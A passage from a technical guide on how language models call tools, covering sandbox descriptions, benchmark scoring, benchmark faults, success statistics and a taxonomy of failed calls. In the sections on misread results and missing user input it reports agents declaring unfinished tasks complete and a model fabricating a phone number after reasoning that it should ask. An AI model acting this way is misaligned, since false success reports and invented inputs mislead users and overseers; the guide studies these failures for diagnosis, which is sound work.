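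*LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON* (Willison, 2024) describes a test of four models by Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding assistant Aider. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 60.5% of the tasks when it wrote code in Markdown and 54.1% when it wrote it in JSON. For the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the figures were 60.0% and 59.6%. The gap was larger for some older models. In Aider's earlier *GPT code editing benchmarks*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote worse code when they returned it through function calls.

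With a current model, free text is a sensible choice for long programs but makes little difference for short commands. Developers who use Claude can avoid most of the escaping by giving the program its own string parameter, because Anthropic's template tells Claude to write strings as they are and to use JSON only for lists and objects. Code inside a list of files, for example, would still need escaping.

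The application can do far more damage than the model. When Li and colleagues pasted correct commands into JSON without escaping them, the success rate fell by 51.8 to 66.1 percentage points, but using a proper JSON encoder prevented the loss. The success rate fell by 55.4 to 73.2 points when they put the commands in double quotation marks for a second shell to read, as some programs do to run a command on another machine. Escaping the commands at that point, or saving them as a temporary script, eliminated this loss.

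### What to tell the model about the sandbox

A program can be correct and still fail because the sandbox differs from what the model expects. The description of `run_python` covers the main differences:

- Packages: if the list is missing, the model may import something that isn't installed and waste a call.
- Network: without a warning, the model may try to download data or install a package.
- Files: the model needs the exact folders for reading and saving, or it has to guess a path.
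- Time limit: a model that knows about the 60 seconds can process a sample first or split up a long job.
- State: if the model wrongly assumes that variables persist, its second program stops with an error. If they persist without its knowledge, an old value can slip into a new calculation and produce a wrong answer without an error.

A shell tool's description should also specify the operating system. When Li and colleagues took commands that models had written for macOS and ran them on Linux, success rates changed by up to 8.9 points. The description should also specify whether programs can call the agent's other tools.

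A `custom` tool has only one text input, so it has no separate field for options. The `bash` tool in Fan and colleagues' agent is instead an ordinary function whose arguments are the command, a time limit in seconds and the folder to run it in. The model can therefore allow more time for a slow job, but it has to write the command inside JSON.

### One shell or several tools

A shell can read, search and edit files, so an agent with a shell may not need separate tools for this. Fan and colleagues compared a full set of tools, including `bash`, with `bash` alone. SWE-bench Verified tasks involve fixing problems in existing code, and Terminal-Bench tasks use the command line.

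| Model | SWE-bench Verified, full set | SWE-bench Verified, `bash` only | Terminal-Bench, full set | Terminal-Bench, `bash` only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest model needed the full set. With `bash` alone, it often called unavailable tools that it had learned in training, which ended 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs. The largest model did slightly better with `bash` alone and cost 53% less on SWE-bench Verified, because it combined several operations in one command. Mistral's result depended on the task. The full set also checked edited Python files for errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tools. Developers should test both arrangements with their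 own model and tasks.

### The three tools compared

The table treats the two kinds of database tool separately because they fail in different ways.

| Tool | Freedom of input | Main failure | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Any query, with typed filters | An added word or filter hides the best page | Review logged queries and repeat empty searches without filters |
| Database, SQL | Any query that the account permits | The query runs but answers a different question | Show the interpretation to the user and test questions with known answers |
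| Database, fixed queries | Typed values only | No query fits, or the model uses one that measures something else | Compare the chosen query's definition with the user's question |
| Code execution | Any program that the sandbox permits | Bad escaping or a wrong assumption about the sandbox breaks the program | Run the program and inspect its output, because 23% to 47% of Li and colleagues' failed runs still reported success |

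## Measuring how reliably the tools are used

A developer who rewrites a description or tightens a schema needs to know whether the model now uses the tool better. One good call proves little, because the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Developers usually collect many tasks, run the agent on all of them and have software score the results. Public benchmarks do this with a fixed set of tools so people can compare models.

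### Four ways to score a call

The easiest method is to compare the model's call with an expected call. The scoring program parses both into a function name and a set of arguments (an abstract syntax tree, or AST), so spacing and field order make no difference. This works even if the tool doesn't exist yet. But several calls can be equally good. If the expected call to `get_weather` has `Paris, France` as the city, a model that writes `Paris` fails unless the test's author listed that as another correct answer. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, give the difficulty of judging whether a call is valid as one of two reasons why function calling had no standard benchmark before theirs.

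Another method is to run the call and check the result. This exposes made-up functions and arguments that the service rejects, and it accepts any call that returns the right data. But a wrong call can also run without an error, as the shop's revenue query did. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) deliberately includes this case in its tests. It generates functions with random names, each of which returns the correct number only for exactly the right inputs. Any other input produces a random number and no error message, so a test that only counted calls without errors would miss the mistake.

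If a task changes something, the scoring program can ignore the individual calls and inspect the system afterwards. For a hotel booking, it would check that the booking exists with the right dates and customer. The agent can then take any route. But if the correct final state is the same as the initial one, an agent that does nothing will pass. The method also misses harm that the agent later reverses. An agent that cancels the wrong booking and then recreates it leaves the database as it should be, but the guest may have received a cancellation email. *Prefix Executability* (2026) deals with this by replaying an agent's calls step by step instead of scoring only the final state.

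The last method is to have another model judge the agent's answer or the full record of its actions. A judge model can handle free text, such as a summary of a Slack discussion, but its verdicts are less consistent. In *Agent Seer*, two judge models from different companies scored the same conversations. Their scores agreed fairly well for tool calls (a correlation of 0.79) but much less for coherence (0.42). It seems safer to ask a judge narrow questions about facts than broad ones about quality.

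### The main benchmarks

BFCL started with single requests, which might need one call, several calls at once or a choice among functions. According to PyPI's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, version 2 added data from companies and open-source contributors, version 3 added conversations and tasks with several steps, and version 4 added web search and memory. Version 4 dates from July 2025 and is still current. LLM Reference's *BFCL* lists the weights in the benchmark's overall score as 40% for web search and memory, 30% for conversations, 20% for single requests and 10% for abstention. The partial scores are therefore more useful than the overall score to a developer who mainly wants to know how well a model fills in one tool's arguments.

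*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail. It concludes that leading models choose functions fairly well in BFCL's single requests but do much worse when they must track state over several turns. The same benchmark can also measure different things in different papers. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, for example, uses BFCL version 4 to test only how accurately models write arguments.

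The tau-bench benchmarks, from the company Sierra, simulate customer service. One model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight, while the agent being tested has tools and must follow a company policy. The scoring program compares the final database with the expected one and, in some tasks, also checks what the agent told the customer. The first version came out in June 2024. Barres, one of the developers, dates τ²-Bench to June 2025 and τ³-Bench to March 2026.

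Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement introduced a harder banking domain. The agent has to search 698 internal documents, about 195,000 tokens, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. To resolve a disputed payment, it may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) gives an average of 9.5 tool calls per task. The best model at release, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty, because the model still completed only 40% when Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed.

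Other benchmarks use real MCP servers, including MCP-Universe, which Hasan and colleagues used to test descriptions. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) is larger, with 1,000 tasks on 36 servers. Most tasks need three to six calls across more than one server. For each task, Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, gives the model 10 to 25 tools, including plausible ones that the task doesn't need. A judge model scores the answer on each claim it should contain, giving 0, 0.5 or 1, and the answer passes if the average is at least 0.75. In one task, the user asks for the abstract of a research paper and the date of a company's most successful advertising campaign. The correct answer has five claims, including that three campaigns are tied for first place.

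With this threshold, an answer with four claims can pass even if one is completely wrong, so a pass rate of 88% doesn't mean that 88% of the answers are free of errors. The judge receives only the final answer, so wasteful or harmful tool calls don't lower the score.

The table shows the highest scores recorded as of late 2026. The figures for the tau-bench domains come from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* and Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*.

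| Benchmark | Highest score | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, version 4 | 77.5% | LLM Reference, April, still highest in October |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 99.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) | LLM Stats, May |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 80.0% (GPT-5.1) | OpenRouter, November |
| τ³-Bench, banking | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max) | Artificial Analysis, December |
| MCP-Atlas | 88.1% (Muse Spark 1.1) | Scale AI, October |

Models have almost no room left to improve in telecom, while banking still separates strong models from weak ones. The banking leaders are very close, though, with Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. GPT-5.1 leads the airline domain, which is odd for such an old model. The airline ranking is a poor guide to which model is best, because the domain has only 50 tasks and OpenRouter uses it to compare the companies that host a model rather than the models themselves.

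MCP-Atlas shows how much a score depends on the test's settings. In April 2026, Scale AI changed the judge, added retries after temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 62.3% to 69.8%. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 54.1%, the score given in Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas*, to 70.3%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5's score. Scores from before and after these changes aren't comparable.

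### Faults in the benchmarks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts read the full records of 496 tasks and decide whether the agent had succeeded. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Official verdicts the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, retail | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
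| BFCL, version 4 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Some scoring errors came from a wrong answer key. In one τ²-Bench task, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the others cost. The agent correctly adds $402 and $306 and answers $708. The scoring program searches for the text "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights, and fails the agent. In another task, a customer asks to return two orders, and the agent transfers the conversation to a human without returning anything. The answer key lists an unchanged database as the correct result, so the agent passes. On BFCL, agents failed because of a difference in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request.

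The audit covers only one model per benchmark, and the researchers offer a competing benchmark. They also list the case about flights under retail, so their breakdown by domain may not be exact. Still, the individual cases are easy to check, and Sierra has confirmed the general problem by correcting wrong expected actions in its airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many of those corrections came from outside audits, including one by Amazon.

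LiveMCPBench had the highest error rate, and its scores also vary a lot between runs. A judge model writes new scoring criteria for each task on every run. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent on the same 95 tasks 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. If each task had independently had a 69% chance of success, the standard deviation would have been about 4.7 points. The actual variation was at least that large, so a single run can't separate models that are only a few points apart. The agent's behaviour also changed between runs, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the variation came from the judge.

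A benchmark's tools can also be faulty. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) checked 34 tools that change data, from four benchmarks, and found seven defects. One τ²-Bench tool adds mobile data to a phone line. Its description requires the line to be active, but its code doesn't check this. In a trial, the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and billed the customer $80. An AgentDojo tool for renting cars repeats the end time in its success message but never stores it.

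The most serious case is MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's records. When an agent sends a valid request to change a record, the reply confirms the change, but the record stays the same. The designers chose this simplification and explained it in their paper, but the agent isn't told about it, and the scoring program treats the confirmation as evidence. A high score shows that the agent sent the right data, but not that it could detect a failed change. The two τ²-Bench defects matter less for published scores because none of the reference solutions triggers them.

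### From single calls to whole tasks

If each call succeeds with probability *p* and the calls are independent, a task that needs *n* correct calls succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.98 and *n* = 20, this gives 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, so a 2% error rate per call makes about a third of 20-call tasks fail.

| Success per call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
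| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

Real calls aren't independent. If the tool returns an error that the model can read, the model can often correct the call. If an agent repairs half of its mistakes, its success rate per call rises from 98% to 99%, and its success rate over 20 calls rises from 67% to 82%. Mistakes that return no error lower the success rate, because a wrong value in one call can carry over into later calls.

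Maekawa and colleagues' tests, where mistakes are silent, show the second effect. GPT-5 solved 72.5% of tasks that needed 5 functions, 38.2% of those that needed 10 and 15.0% of those that needed 20. Solving 72.5% of the 5-function tasks corresponds to 93.8% reliability per call, and at that rate it would have solved 53% of the 10-function tasks and 28% of the 20-function tasks. Its actual results on those longer tasks correspond to about 91% per call, so each step was also less reliable in longer tasks. Many of its calls were valid but contained an outdated or incorrect value from an earlier step. When the researchers repeated the known values to the model at each step, its success rate in one comparison rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. GPT-5 is from 2025 and newer models probably do better, but the same calculation works for any model.

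### How much a score can vary

A score from a limited number of tasks is an estimate. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

$$
1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}
$$

For an agent that scores 80% on 100 tasks, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.04, or about 8 percentage points, so its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. At the same score, the margin for the airline domain's 50 tasks is 11 points. Scale AI publishes a margin of about 2 points for its 1,000 tasks, which is still larger than the 0.9-point gap between Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which is in second place with 87.2%.

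These margins make it hard to test a new description. If an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks with the old description and 89 of 100 different tasks with the new one, the margin for the difference is about 10 points. The 9-point improvement could therefore be chance, or one set of tasks could have been easier.

Running both descriptions on the same tasks removes the second explanation and weakens the first. The results might look like this:

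| | New description passes | New description fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old description passes | 79 | 1 |
| Old description fails | 10 | 10 |

The description made no difference on 89 tasks, so the evidence comes from the other 11, of which the new description won 10. If the two descriptions were equally good, each of these 11 tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 would occur only about 1.2% of the time. The scores are the same as before, but comparing the results task by task gives good reason to prefer the new description. It also identifies the one task that got worse, so the developer can read it. Vaghasiya and colleagues' testing software matches up tasks in this way and, for conversations, finds the first turn where two runs differ.

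### Success on every attempt

Running each task several times shows how consistently an agent succeeds, which an average success rate does not. If two agents both succeed 80% of the time, one might always complete the same 80 of 100 tasks and never the other 20, while the other has an 80% chance on every task. If each agent attempts every task four times, the first succeeds on all four attempts for 80% of the tasks, but the second does so for only 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A customer with a routine request can therefore rely only on the first agent.

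Researchers write this measure as pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of them does, which would be over 99% for the second agent. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate is:

$$
\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}
$$

With six successes in eight attempts, the average success rate is 75%, but pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. The developer then averages pass^4 over all the tasks.

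Published scores are often plain averages. For example, LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page lists a Sierra test of Qwen3.5 with four attempts per task and an average of 87.9%. Models with very different levels of consistency could have the same average. On the banking tasks, Sierra found that some models with lower averages were much more consistent than others. Repeated attempts don't replace more tasks, because running 50 tasks four times shows only how the agent behaves on those 50, not how it handles other requests.

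### Testing one's own tools

A public benchmark helps a developer choose a model, but it can't show whether that model will use the developer's own tools correctly. The following procedure combines Anthropic's advice with the arithmetic above:

1. Write realistic tasks, each with an outcome that software can check.
2. Set some of the tasks aside and don't look at their results while improving the tools.
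3. Run each of the other tasks several times, starting from the same data every time.
4. Log whether each run passed, along with its errors, calls, tokens and duration.
5. Change one thing, run the same tasks again and compare the results task by task.
6. Once the tools are finished, run the tasks set aside in step 2.

Anthropic gives examples of weak and strong tasks. A weak one is "Search the payment logs for purchase_complete and customer_id=9182", which leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. In the strong version, customer 9182 reports three charges for one purchase, and the agent must find the relevant log entries and determine whether other customers had the same problem. The agent has to choose the tools and search terms itself. Strong tasks may need dozens of calls.

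For the shop, a task might read: "Ana Ruiz has confirmed that she wants two more of the lamp she bought in March. Place the order and give me its number." The agent has to find the right Ana and the right lamp. A short program can check the outcome:

```python
def passed(before, after, reply):
    new = [o for o in after.orders if o not in before.orders]
    return (
        len(new) == 1
        and new[0].customer_id == "C-204"
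        and new[0].product_code == "LAMP-3"
        and new[0].quantity == 2
        and all(o in after.orders for o in before.orders)
        and after.refunds == before.refunds
        and new[0].number in reply
    )
```

The program doesn't prescribe a route, so the agent may find Ana by name or through her earlier order. But it checks that the agent left the other orders and the refunds alone, and that the reply contains the order number. An agent that does nothing fails. Anthropic warns against checks that reject a correct answer because of its formatting or wording. If part of the outcome is free text, the developer can add a judge model and use it only on runs that pass the program's checks. Vaghasiya and colleagues built their own benchmark this way, and its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases. In the other 19, it failed runs that the experts passed. No agent passed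 by merely claiming success. The tasks differ from those in their audit, so these results don't prove that the design is better.

The test should use a copy or a simulation of the real system. A simulated tool can have the same defects that Bellibatlu and colleagues found, so it is worth calling each one by hand and then reading the record it should have changed.

Writing tasks takes time, but a model can draft them. *Agent Seer* generates requests, expected calls and made-up tool results from the tool definitions alone. The drafts need checking, because the main fault in most of them was a wrong value in an expected call. If these values aren't corrected, a test will mark some good calls as failures.

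Each run can produce one line in a log:

```json
{"task": "reorder-lamp", "description": "B", "run": 3, "passed": false, "errors": 2, "calls": 6, "tokens": 18400, "seconds": 31}
```

The extra figures matter when two versions have similar success rates, since one may need twice as many calls. The developer should also keep the full record of each run. Anthropic suggests asking the agent for feedback on the tools but warns that what the agent leaves out may matter more than what it includes.

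Held-out tasks show whether tools work beyond the tasks used to improve them. The Amazon team's high score on BFCL, for example, may not carry over to new requests. Scale AI keeps half of the MCP-Atlas tasks private for a similar reason. GPT-5.5 passed 79.4% of the public half and, by calculation from its overall score, 71.2% of the private half. By the same calculation, the figures for the first Muse Spark are 82.4% and 82.0%. If the public tasks were easier, both models should show a gap. Some models may have seen public tasks in training, but this comparison can't prove it.

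Anthropic used held-out tasks to evaluate its internal Slack and Asana tools. Its developers based the tasks on the company's own workspace, with real projects, documents and messages. A simple program ran each task in its own loop, giving the agent one prompt and the tools. The developers then pasted the records of these runs into Claude Code, which found problems and rewrote the tools, and they repeated the process. On the held-out tasks, the rewritten tools did better than both the versions Anthropic's researchers wrote by hand and Claude's first versions. Since each round could change several things, the result is evidence for the procedure as a whole more than for any one change.

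## Diagnosing failed calls

After a test shows that a run failed, the developer still has to find out why. The last error in the log is often misleading, because one bad call can spoil the calls after it. It is better to find the first mistake and identify its type, since different types need different remedies.

### Nine kinds of failure

The table follows the stages of a call in order, from deciding to make it to reading its result. Most examples use the shop and hotel tools from earlier.

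| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| No call when the task needs one | The user asks whether an order has shipped, and the model replies "It should arrive soon" without looking it up. |
| A tool that doesn't exist | The model calls `shop_cancel_order`, but the shop has no such tool. |
| The wrong tool | To change an order, the model calls `shop_create_order` instead of `shop_update_order`. |
| A missing argument | A call to `book_room` leaves out `nights`. |
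| An invented or superfluous argument | The model adds a price limit of 100 euros that the user never set. |
| A wrong type or format | The call contains `"guests": "two"` or `"check_in": "3 April"`. |
| A valid but wrong value | The call books a room for C-204, but the user is a different Ana. |
| A call made too early | The model calls `book_room` before `search_hotels`, with a hotel ID that it made up. |
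| A misread result | A tool reports success with zero replacements, and the model tells the user that it changed the text. |

Albayaydh and colleagues describe two other ways to divide failures, one with seven types of error and another with four. The types also overlap. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found more than one kind of argument failure in over half of its failed runs. A made-up hotel ID, for example, is both an invented value and a sign of an early call. If the right value could only have come from a call the model hadn't made yet, it is best to record an early call, because the remedy is to correct the order of the calls.

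### Tools that the model ignores

When a model ignores a suitable tool, the log shows no error, so the failure is easy to miss. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on 309 desktop tasks with two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model: one that reasons before acting and one that doesn't. Both could click and type on the screen or call MCP tools. Of the 230 tasks with a suitable tool, the reasoning version called a tool on only 55 (23.9%) and the non-reasoning version on 32 (13.9%). For the video player VLC, 16 of 17 tasks had a suitable tool, but neither version ever called one.

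In this test, the agent could sometimes finish a task by clicking, so ignoring a tool wasn't always a mistake. Having the tools raised the reasoning version's success rate from 30.5% to 34.5% but lowered the non-reasoning version's from 25.4% to 19.5%. Training the model with a reward for calling tools raised tool use on spreadsheet tasks from 3% to 33% but didn't improve accuracy on new tasks. Getting a model to call a tool therefore isn't enough if it uses the tool badly.

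Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, tested 24 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,750 requests involving real web APIs. For every model, the most common error in choosing tools was leaving out a tool that the task needed, which made up between 50% and 94% of these errors.

If Claude isn't calling tools when it should, Anthropic suggests adding "Use the tools to investigate before responding." to the system prompt. The instruction "Always call a tool first before responding." has a stronger effect, but it can cause unnecessary calls.

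### Nonexistent and wrong tools

Strong models seldom invent tools. In tests by Maekawa and colleagues, calls to a nonexistent function made up 2.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed calls and 0.0% of the other six models'. In *Agent Seer*, only 3 of 893 calls named a tool that wasn't in the definitions. All three named real Git commands (`fetch`, `revert` and `filter-repo`) that the Git server didn't offer but the model evidently knew from training. Fan and colleagues' non-reasoning version invented tool names 97 times, but all in two tasks.

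The share of invalid calls varies widely between models. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on trip planning and counted the calls that were invalid, mainly because of a wrong tool name or argument name. The share was 0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.01% for GPT-5, 5% for Claude Sonnet 4, 20% for GPT-4o and 32.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because Qwen3-8B is as small as Llama-3.1-8B and fewer than 1% of its calls were invalid.

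Figures on how often models choose the wrong tool from those that exist are harder to find. In *Agent Seer*, the choice of tools was flawless in 77% of the records and completely wrong in 4%. Zhang and Zhu have no category for this error. They probably count it as an omission, because the right tool is never called.

### Missing, superfluous and wrong arguments

Arguments go wrong more often than tool choice does. In *Agent Seer*'s generated test cases, only 42% of the 391 records had flawless arguments. The most common fault was a wrong value, which occurred in 223 records, compared with 31 for a wrong type, 16 for a missing argument and 11 for a wrong argument name. A judge model from another company also found wrong values to be by far the most common fault.

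Some of these mistakes come from the design of the tools. The Git server's tools have 11.2 parameters on average, 95% of them optional. Seven of the tools have a parameter called `ref`, which can mean the commit to start from, the commit to compare against or the object to show. On the server for the Redis data store, the model often left out the optional expiry time when the request implied that the data should be temporary. These calls were valid, but the data would never have expired.

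Zhang and Zhu sorted argument errors into incorrect, missing and extra arguments. Incorrect arguments were the most common type for 19 of the 24 models. Among the other five, Hammer2.1-7B, a small model trained for tool calling, mostly left arguments out (64% of its errors), while Yi-1.5-9B most often added extra ones (42%).

Larger models also have individual weaknesses. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents escape-room-style puzzles, where each tool's output helps to unlock the next. The table shows how many calls per puzzle lacked a required argument, for puzzles with 20 linked tools and objects. The last column divides this by the average number of calls.

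| Model | Calls with a missing argument, per puzzle | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.5 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 10.9 | 9% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 13.4 | 9% |

GPT-5 was also the only model that wrote calls in the wrong format, up to twice per puzzle. Yet in Maekawa and colleagues' tests, 0.0% of GPT-5's failed calls had the wrong number of arguments. Call errors therefore probably depend on both the model and how the environment presents its tools.

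### Calls made too early

Maekawa and colleagues' functions form chains, so the model has to run some of them to get the inputs for others. In every model they tested, most failed calls used a value that no earlier step had produced:

| Model | Value not yet known | Known value, but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.8% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.3% | 17.9% |
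| Qwen3 | 74.0% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.2% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.8% | 33.2% |

In one run, GPT-5 skipped some of the functions it needed and then called the final function twice with unrelated values. In another, it had obtained the right value but used one from an irrelevant function instead. Irrelevant functions did the most harm when their data types matched those of the functions the task needed.

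Long chains cause more trouble than the number of functions alone. With ten functions, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of the tasks when nine fed directly into the tenth, but fewer than 30% when the longest chain had four to eight links.

In the escape-room puzzles, Guo and colleagues tested newer models and measured the share of calls depending on earlier results that were made before those results existed. In the shortest puzzles, the share was below 9% for most models. In puzzles with 20 linked tools and objects, it was 17.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, 22.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 45.1% for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. These puzzles may encourage guessing, however, because after each failed call the agent learns which arguments were wrong. It can therefore use guesses to find the right arguments, which would be a poor strategy with a tool that charges a customer's card.

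Repeating known values to the model at each step, which helped GPT-5, takes only a small wrapper around each tool. The wrapper adds a list of all values so far to every result:

```json
{"hotel_id": "H-0412", "known_values": {"customer_id": "C-204", "hotel_id": "H-0412"}}
```

This made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, or made them slightly worse. The list also repeats any wrong values the model picked up earlier.

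### Misread results

Fan and colleagues counted how often an agent ended a task as complete when the task was unfinished. This happened on 67 of the 309 tasks (21.7%) with the reasoning version and on 102 (33%) with the non-reasoning version. Misread tool results can't explain all of these cases, since the reasoning version called a tool on only 55 tasks. But some results are easy to misread. A find-and-replace tool can return "success" when it ran without an error but replaced nothing. A result that includes the number of replacements is much harder to misread.

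Malformed tool results can also lead to invalid arguments. When Xiong and colleagues damaged the JSON in tool results, the share of GPT-4o-mini's runs in which an argument didn't fit the tool's specification rose to 7.3%. It stayed between 1.3% and 3.2% when they changed results in other ways, such as renaming fields. An application that cuts long results at a fixed length can accidentally cause the same damage.

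### Why the figures differ

The studies disagree partly because they count different things.

| Study | Models | Tasks | What the percentages are shares of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maekawa and colleagues | 7, from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5 | Chains of made-up functions | Failed calls |
| Zhang and Zhu | 24, from 2024 and early 2025 | Requests for real web APIs | Errors in tool choice or in arguments |
| *Agent Seer* | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Writing test cases for 7 MCP servers | Test records |
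| Guo and colleagues | 11, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Escape-room puzzles | Calls that depend on earlier results |
| Qian and colleagues | 10, up to GPT-5 | Travel planning | All calls |
| Xiong and colleagues | 4, including GPT-4o-mini | Tasks with one input altered | Test runs |
| Fan and colleagues | 2 versions of Qwen3-VL-8B | Desktop tasks | Tasks |

A share of errors can make a good model look bad because it doesn't show how many errors the model made. In Zhang and Zhu's test, GPT-4o chose tools more accurately than any other model, yet invented tools account for 47% of its few errors in tool choice and none of Gemini 2.0 Pro's. Shares of different totals also can't be compared directly. For calls made too early, GPT-5's 79.6% is a share of its failed calls, whereas Claude Opus 4.6's 17.1% is a share of all its calls.

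The tasks also limit which mistakes a model can make. Most requests in the International Tool Calling dataset need only one tool, so a model has few chances to make a call too early. Maekawa and colleagues use arbitrary three-digit numbers as values, so a model can't work them out from general knowledge, as it could with the capital of Peru. *Agent Seer*'s scores come from a small model writing test cases from definitions, not from an agent serving users.

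Across the studies, stronger models rarely fail because of a tool's name or the form of a call. Most of their mistakes involve argument values or the order of calls. Yu and colleagues likewise found that few failed calls break the schema. None of the studies includes Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so failure rates for current models could be considerably lower.

### When the user leaves something out

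A model can sometimes fill in a missing value without asking the user. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the agents handled missing values well when they could work them out from the rest of the request or look them up with another tool. If neither is possible, the model needs to ask, but models often guess instead.

Early evidence came from NoisyToolBench, a 2024 benchmark on which models tended to make up plausible values for missing arguments, according to Albayaydh and colleagues. The proposed explanation was that models are trained to predict the next piece of text, and a plausible value is a likely continuation. Anthropic still documents this behaviour for Claude, in the weather example where the model fills in New York.

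Anthropic adds that Claude Sonnet is more likely to ask for a missing value if the prompt tells it to think before calling a tool. But thinking doesn't always prevent a guess. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on requests that lacked a required value. The model noticed the missing value in 95% of its responses but asked the user for it in only 65%. In one case, a user wanted to set up two-factor authentication but hadn't given a phone number. The model decided in its reasoning to ask for the number, but then called the tool with `+1234567890`.

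Training can reduce this. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of nearly identical situations, such as one where the user has given a phone number and one where they haven't. After training, the model passed 48.8% of the BFCL conversations with missing arguments, up from 37.9%.

A guess does lasting harm when the tool changes something. In a case from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user wants to add a company to a stock watchlist but doesn't say which one. The model assumes Apple and adds it. When the user then names Zeta Corp, the model adds that too but leaves Apple on the list.

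*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports on 300 sessions in which larger models had incomplete instructions and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The paper describes GPT-5.2 as asking too much. That seems harsh, since every task had incomplete instructions, although an agent could complete some of them anyway.

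In another experiment, Gulati and colleagues took away the question tool and supplied the missing information themselves after a set share of the work. These are the results on tasks from MCP-Atlas, where a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds:

| When the agent got the information | Solved, goal missing | Solved, input missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
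| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A missing goal means the agent doesn't know exactly what to produce, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use. The groups are small, so the percentages are rough, but the drop for goals is large. In the 300 sessions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first question on average 43% and 50% of the way through, too late for an answer about the goal to help much.

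Developers can tell the model to establish the goal before making any calls. They can also forbid guessing in a risky field's description, for example with "Ask the user for this number if they haven't given it." The application should leave `tool_choice` at `auto`, because a model that has to make a call can't reply with a question unless asking is itself a tool.

### Finding the faulty part

The same error message can come from a fault in the request, the server, the definition or the model. Four checks help to separate them:

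1. Read everything the model had seen before the mistake. If the right value wasn't there and no tool could supply it, the fault lies in the request.
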